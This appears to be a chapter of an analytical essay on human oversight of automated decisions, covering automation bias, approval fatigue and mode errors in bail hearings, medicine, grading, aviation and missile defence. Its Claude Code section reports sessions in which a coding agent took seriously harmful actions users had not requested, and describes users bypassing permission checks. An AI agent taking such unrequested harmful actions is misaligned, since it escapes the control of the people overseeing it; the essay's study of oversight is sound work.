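The participants adjusted 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them, but they targeted their adjustments poorly. They changed 64 per cent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 per cent of those that were off by 26 ranks or more, and they made smaller corrections to the worst errors.

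This is perhaps less surprising than it sounds, because the participants saw the same profile that the algorithm used, and a student record that misled the algorithm would probably mislead them too. They also had no expertise in the task and received no feedback. The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt reviewers who know nothing the machine doesn't, but it is a poor guide to what a radiologist can do with a mammogram.

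In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests several reasons why reviewers make unhelpful changes to AI recommendations. Reviewers want to contribute something, especially if they are responsible for the result. They also underestimate the AI's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and trust human judgement more. An overseer who thinks a 95 per cent accurate machine is right 80 per cent of the time will put the odds that it is right at 4 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, and will override it far too readily.

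### Judges who override risk scores

Bail hearings are a test of human review by experienced professionals with real authority. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant, if released before trial, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge sees the score and a recommendation, and can ignore both.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, for an overall rate of 18 per cent.

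The quality of these overrides is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Cases reached judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the results of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how all defendants at each level of risk would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. The release rates have to match because a judge who overrides the algorithm may simply be more lenient, which is a difference in values and not a mistake.

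On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm, but 90 per cent did worse, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. The difference seems to lie in how they used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's financial resources, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. So information that the algorithm does not use helps only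 if the overseer can tell which parts of it matter.

Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would require knowing who they are, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show this reliably. Public scrutiny doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

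Judges did better in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. At randomly selected hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a recommendation to release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, and agreed about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it. Seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, but following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble.

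The judge with the score therefore beat the machine alone but not the unaided judge, which is the reverse of the fake-review result. The contrast with the mid-Atlantic study comes partly from the method. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Wisconsin analysis used the tool's recommendations as they were. These were harsher than the judge's decisions: the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. The tool may rank defendants well but have too strict a cut-off, like the mammography software in London.

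Whether review helps also depends on how heavily each kind of error counts. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how heavily an unnecessary cash bail must count, relative to a wrongly lenient decision, before the data clearly favour the judge. The ratio was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crime. Below those ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not clearly favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

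Neither study settles how judges and algorithms compare in general, because each covers one place and one tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Is accuracy the only aim?

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. According to In-Mind's article on oversight, people also expect a human in the process to be able to explain the decision, consider individual circumstances, change their mind and answer for the result. A patient may reasonably prefer a hospital where a doctor reviews DocBot's plans, even if the doctor makes them slightly less accurate.

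This reply has force, but the break-even condition still matters. In the worked example, the less careful overseer adds 8.5 errors per 1,000 decisions. A hospital might accept those errors to have a doctor who can be held responsible, but it should know how many it is accepting. The doctor also has to provide what patients think they are getting. The article warns that if the doctor can't explain DocBot's diagnosis or has no authority to change it, their presence may lead patients to trust the system more than they should. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Zurich experiment, where confidence rose and predictions got slightly worse.

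Some of these aims also don't require a person to approve every recommendation. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis needs a doctor with the time and authority to reconsider it. That doctor could hear objections after DocBot has decided, and so focus on cases where someone has a reason to think the machine is wrong.

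## Why do people accept wrong recommendations?

Overseers accept some wrong recommendations because they have no evidence against them, as in the Zurich experiment. But people also approve errors even when the evidence against them is on the same screen, and even when they know the machine is sometimes wrong. Psychologists studied this in simulated cockpits long before programmers supervised AI agents.

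### Errors of commission and omission

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of studies on what they called automation bias. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine failed to report.

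*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, a program that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six.

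Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid handled well and lost about six on the rest. Whether that is a good trade depends on the events, since one missed warning in a real cockpit could matter more than 11 prompt radio calls.

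On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time. They expected more mistakes than it made, and still did not check for them. Telling overseers that a machine is fallible may therefore do little good when they have other work to do.

Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People may act on the machine's instruction before looking at anything else, or they may look at the other evidence and give it too little weight. Putting that evidence next to the recommendation might help people who never looked at it, but not those who looked and still sided with the machine.

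Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of commission and omission as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction prompts a trained person to check it, but nothing prompts them to check when an alert is missing.

Errors of omission are a particular problem for a human in the loop, because an approval step draws the reviewer's attention to what the machine recommended and away from what it missed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they read without AI. The study was small and its cases included far more AI errors than a clinic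 would see, but the result suggests that readers took the absence of a prompt to mean there was no cancer.

### Anchoring on an answer already shown

When people see a number before making an estimate, their estimate tends to stay close to that number. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it doesn't require special trust in computers. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by similar amounts whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

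In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how 1,339 teachers in Greece responded to wrong grades. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The proposed score was always 5 out of 10, but the work deserved either an 8 (four correct answers) or a 2 (one correct answer). The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

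When the proposed score was too low, the teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had suggested it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposed score was too high, the teachers' grades were off by about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

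The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors, although the 22 per cent figure attracted most of the attention. The teachers could have worked out the right grade by counting the correct answers. But when the proposed score was three points too low, their grades were still off by about half of that error, and when it was three points too high, by more than 60 per cent of it. Anchoring is the obvious explanation, but the experiment can't prove it because every teacher saw a proposed score. Some may have given a weak student extra marks out of kindness.

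It is less clear why the AI label mattered only when the score was too low. The teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than a human colleague, but "distrust didn't make them more vigilant", according to Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she suggests that people read strictness as a sign of competence.

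The evidence for that explanation is thin. The teachers rated the grader only after they had marked the work, so their decisions may have shaped their ratings. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the AI was strict, though the gap was smaller then. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers appeared to defer most to the strict AI, but this finding is also tentative because Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap.

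The experiment made the error about as easy to catch as it could be, because each teacher had only one grade to check, a list of the correct answers, and no pressure to finish other marking. Real grading is more ambiguous, so teachers might rely more on a proposed score, or they might form their own view first. Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's is one possible remedy for anchoring.

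### Do experience and training protect people?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience makes radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a BI-RADS category, a standard way of describing what a breast scan shows. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

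| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years' experience (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023) and caught over twice as many errors as the inexperienced readers. They still missed more than half, although this figure is imprecise because there were only five of them. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested a higher category than the correct one.

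The radiologists also overrode correct suggestions, choosing the wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. The supposed AI was right in 28 of the 40 test cases, so review would improve on it only if the catch rate was more than 2.3 times the false override rate. The ratio was about 1.0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 1.3 for the moderately experienced and 2.6 for the very experienced. On these figures, only the very experienced group did better than the system alone, and only slightly.

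The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in everyday practice. As Sánchez points out, real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's care depended on the experiment's readings. The radiologists also never read the scans without suggestions, so nobody can tell how many of their mistakes they would have made anyway.

One might expect training about AI to help more than general experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

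The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

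Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants given sound suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on average and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Those given sound suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given flawed ones.

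These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If those three account for the entire loss, scores on them were about 28 points lower with the flawed suggestions. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice, so some of the difference may reflect help that the group given flawed advice missed, rather than harm from the errors.

The course did not stop physicians from accepting wrong recommendations, but it may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. A later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that physicians scored higher when they saw a rating of each suggestion's likely accuracy.

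### Complacency after a good record

Complacency means checking a machine less when it has usually been right. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They report that the question remains unsettled, and they use the two terms interchangeably.

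Distinguishing complacency from automation bias still has some value. A child-welfare worker who stops opening families' records because the risk score has nearly always matched them is complacent. If the worker opens the record, sees that it contradicts the score and follows the score anyway, that is automation bias without any lapse in checking. A manager could detect the complacency by counting how often workers open the records, but that count would not reveal the automation bias.

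Complacency can be a sensible response to a reliable machine. If checking a recommendation takes two minutes and one in 20 is wrong, a careful overseer will find an error every 40 minutes on average. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error will take nearly seven hours. An overseer with other work has good reason to spend those hours on it, unless the errors are very harmful. The incentive to check therefore weakens as the machine improves, even though the organisation may be relying on the overseer to catch the rare failures.

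An approved error looks like any other approval, so the machine's record may seem better than it is. This encourages the overseer to skip more checks, which makes it harder to notice when the machine becomes less reliable.

Workload makes this worse, but people can rely too heavily on a machine even when they have only one task. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research suggesting that the main problem is cognitive overload, which can come from one demanding task or from several at once. The harder it is to verify that a machine is working properly, the more likely people are to trust it when they shouldn't. The students in Skitka's experiment had easy checks, but they had to read the gauges while steering with a joystick, which may help explain why they did badly.

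### Approval fatigue

Unlike complacency, which depends on how well the machine has performed, approval fatigue depends on how many requests the overseer has had to answer, so it could also affect someone supervising a mediocre machine. An AI coding agent that needs approval for each command can produce many requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large study of such approvals. In auto mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, replaces most requests for approval with an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking the user.

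The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. At some point, each tester had to approve or reject a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

The testers added little to the check. The check stopped 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six of the 116 that the check allowed, or about 5 per cent. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

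Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could other things. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Fifty uneventful requests could also have led testers to trust the system and become complacent.

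Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have done so partly because they had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own code or a real project. A developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them but not for what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task.

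Another reason for caution is that the study appeared in an announcement promoting the product that did better. It also gives no false override rate for the testers or the check. This matters because a check that blocked every command would have a catch rate of 100 per cent but be useless. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so wide that more careful testers would probably have narrowed it but not closed it.

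Anthropic also has data from real use. Developers may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, and they approve 97 per cent of them. That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are safe and a perfect overseer would also approve most of them. But users are evidently willing to refuse the agent, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The two rates measure different things. Users may reject a plan that contains no error because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. Plans are also easier to judge in one respect, because users know what they want done, while judging a single command may require knowing which files it will change and whether anyone still needs them. The difference between the rates suggests that people think harder about the direction of the work than about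 one of many small steps, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Sixty-two per cent of users have also, at some point, used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking permission for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. An overseer who is tired of approving commands can therefore take themselves out of the loop, and the approval rate won't reflect this because it counts only the requests that people still receive.

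Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but less strongly than it may appear, because users had chosen which mode to work in, perhaps for different kinds of task, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

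### When people ignore good advice

People also reject recommendations that they should accept. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians made decisions before and after receiving new diagnostic evidence. Some learned that this evidence was an AI prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. Although the two were equally accurate, physicians changed their estimates 41 per cent less in response to the AI.

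About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI prediction. They worked in clinics that used less technology than others, but they treated patients and prescribed drugs much as their colleagues did. The physicians who did use the prediction mistakenly gave positive and negative results equal weight, even though one was more informative than the other. Together, these problems led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics with the AI's help than without it.

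Radiologists showed a similar pattern in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Seeing more information about the patient improved their performance on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgment, even when both were based on the same evidence.

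Agreement between a radiologist and an AI is weaker evidence when both rely on the same information. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of disease, then sees a faint shadow that raises them to 3 to 1. The AI, looking at the same scan, also puts the odds at 3 to 1. The combined odds would be 9 to 1 if the two opinions rested on separate evidence, but they should stay at 3 to 1 if both rest entirely on the same shadow. A radiologist who overlooks this overlap can become overconfident when the AI agrees, even while undervaluing it when it disagrees.

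Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which access to good advice seems to have helped physicians very little. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test these explanations.

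People can trust AI both too much and too little. In the same set of readings, the radiologists in the mammography experiment accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. A general warning to be more sceptical would probably lead them to reject more suggestions of both kinds, which could easily do more harm than good if the machine is accurate.

Overseers need a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and this is much easier in some tasks than in others. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis that a chatbot proposes in fluent prose may take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped clinicians with detection but not with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested this directly.

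If people can't learn to weigh AI predictions properly, it may be a mistake to have them use those predictions. In the 2023 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would then usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

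## What happens when operators lose track of what the machine is doing?

An alert operator who is sceptical of a machine can still make a serious mistake by misjudging what it is about to do. The owner of the alarm clock set to p.m. went wrong because they did not know what state it was in, not because they trusted it too much.

More complicated machines can go wrong in more ways. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode as the way a system behaves, and trace mode problems to three sources. People may misidentify the current mode, know the mode but not understand how the machine behaves in it, or fail to predict the result of the next mode change. These correspond roughly to the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. Each part of a machine can also have its own modes, so the state of the whole machine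 is a combination of them. Five subsystems with four modes each would give 1,024 combinations.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the machine is in another. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, mode errors require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. A remote control that works both a television and a speaker can cause a mode error, while a plain light switch can't. A related problem is the automation surprise, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect, often because it has changed mode by itself.

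### Pilots and the flight management system

In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, of Ohio State University, studied how airline pilots used the flight management system, the computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. A pilot can let it follow the whole route or give it single targets, such as a heading or an altitude. The system changes mode when the pilot selects a new one, but also by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches its target altitude.

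Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a trainer for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen already had airline experience in the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the twenty had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

They did much worse on questions about modes. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots the autothrottle drives the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again. The pilots knew that the autothrottle was on, but most did not understand what it would do. Sixteen of the 20 left out the step of disconnecting it, and only three of those remembered it when the researchers asked about it directly.

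Some pilots also failed to notice a change in the system's state. Late in the flight, the researchers cut the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance markers vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong.

An earlier survey had found that pilots sometimes failed to foresee what the automation would do. A pilot can program a descent into the computer, but the aircraft won't leave its cruising altitude unless the pilot has also set a lower altitude on a separate panel. Pilots who forgot this were surprised when the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started down.

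The experiment was small, and the pilots described an aborted take-off instead of performing one. Some said afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand, although Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who had not expected the throttles to move would react in time. But the gap between how pilots did on routine tasks and how they did on questions about modes is hard to dismiss. Pilots had learned procedures that worked but could not always explain why, and most of them would have passed a check of ordinary performance.

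Sarter and Woods attributed this to the cockpit displays as well as to training. The information about what the system was doing was usually available, but pilots had to collect it from several displays and work out what it meant, often during a busy climb or descent.

### The Tornado

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot (a human in the loop), and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it (a human on the loop).

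Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with such systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded skies, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

Those skies were especially crowded during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 4,500 for a missile, there would have been about as many false missiles as real ones. The board judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight certain interceptions and one probable. But it found that the operating procedures were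 largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next:

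1. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fitted them.
2. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic query, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. This is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. No reply came, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault.
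3. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.
4. They fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

Scharre reports that the Patriot was in a mode that required human approval for each shot. A human was in the loop in the strict sense and gave approval.

This was misplaced trust. The crew knew which mode the Patriot was in, knew that their approval would launch an interceptor, and meant to launch one. They were wrong about the target, so a clearer display of the mode would not have helped. They also misjudged the machine's current reliability, which is part of its state. But someone who has lost track of a mode needs information about the machine, while this crew needed independent evidence about the object in the sky to catch their error.

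The crew had very little such evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through another battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. They had not received the codes for a second type of IFF query. Waiting might have helped, because the Tornado was changing course and the software would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

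The Tornado's own crew did not know that their IFF was broken. The most likely fault was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The air force had a procedure for returning with broken IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Hawley writes, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before a Patriot fired, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

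On 2 April the radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode and had what looked like a valid target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. Hawley thinks that the interceptor switched on its own seeker, searched for a missile, and found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. Scharre writes that Army investigators never established for certain why the interceptor hit that aircraft.

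This was a clear mode error. In semi-automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers would have left the decision to fire for later, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to a decision to fire. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, in the heat of the moment, what readying a launcher would do.

Under the standby arrangement, no launcher could fire until a person acted, so in one sense a person was back in the loop. But people ordinarily thought of the act that released the weapon as preparation, so the director allowed the machine to fire without realizing it. Requiring human approval will not prevent this unless the person knows what counts as approval.

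An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft, since the system had classified it as a missile. He also notes that in both shoot-downs the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came, and the restriction did no harm.

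### A sudden handover and a hidden function

Pilots can also lose track of automation when it stops working. On 1 June 2009 Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) summarises the French investigators' findings. Ice on parts of the aircraft made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots, now flying by hand, stalled the aircraft, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift, and did not recover.

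Airbus aircraft have hard limits that normally stop a pilot from doing anything that would lead to a loss of control. The crew stalled the aircraft that night, so the limits can't have been working as usual. A pilot used to that protection would have had to notice it was missing while dealing with everything else.

Many people later asked how the pilots could have missed the stall warning. Kahn and colleagues answer that it was one of a flurry of alerts that made the situation extremely hard to understand. The pilots also had reason to doubt their instruments, because their speed readings had just disagreed. They had to take over with the same bad information that had caused the autopilot to hand over control.

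Scharre cites the crash as an example of people trusting automation too little and intervening when they did not need to. This seems too simple, because the autopilot had already switched off and someone had to fly the aircraft. Too little trust does fit the crew's failure to act on the stall warning, however. Others have blamed the loss of manual flying skill.

Boeing instead gives the pilot final authority, with soft limits that warn but can be overridden. The 737 MAX departed from this in practice. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, and did not properly explain the change to pilots. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. A third flight narrowly avoided a crash.

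In theory, pilots were still in charge because they could override MCAS, but they could hardly recognise that it was misbehaving if they did not know it existed. This problem is more fundamental than an ordinary mode error, in which operators forget a mode they have learned about. More vigilance would have shown the pilots that the aircraft was moving strangely, but not why.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots on the three flights responded differently from one another, and not in the way Boeing had assumed. Boeing had relied on its assumption that pilots would catch the failure when it classified how hazardous an MCAS malfunction would be.

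Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither company's philosophy is inherently safer, as long as the company applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. The companies' overall safety records are better evidence for this than the accidents, because the normal design broke down in each accident.

### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

Operators' own judgement can also fail, and the USS *Vincennes* is a strong case against concluding from these accidents that they should trust it more. On 3 July 1988, the crew of this American warship in the Strait of Hormuz mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

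The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) cites the official investigation's finding that Aegis accurately showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew reported that it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, a claim Ding does not make. On either account, the passengers would probably have lived if the crew had read the altitude correctly and believed it.

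The crew were under great stress. They were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Later inquiries blamed "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit evidence to the event one expects.

But the machine's design was also partly at fault. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling. To find out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, in the middle of a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for adding an indicator.

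Aegis, which gives each aircraft it tracks a number, may also have reassigned the airliner's number to another aircraft. According to one reconstruction, it automatically switched the airliner from track 4474 to a number that another ship had assigned, then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked about 4474, they would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

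If this is what happened, the crew made much the same kind of mistake as the Patriot director. They did not know that a familiar input had changed its meaning. The reconstruction is uncertain, and another theory is that someone mistook the aircraft's decreasing distance for its altitude. Either way, the crew misunderstood the situation even though Aegis had accurate data, so a test of Aegis alone would have missed the problem.

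### How the Army and Navy organised their crews

Patriot and Aegis do similar jobs, and both can fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues use them to compare how two organisations treat similar machines.

The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its own reviewers later criticised the training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may not be working properly.

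Army crews went along with a machine that was wrong, and a Navy crew overrode one that was right. Each service's habits may have made its accident likely, but three shoot-downs are very little evidence. The manual also dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* incident, so it can't show how that crew had trained. It is also less cautious than it first appears, since it states that if an aircraft does not answer and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An unanswered IFF query contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

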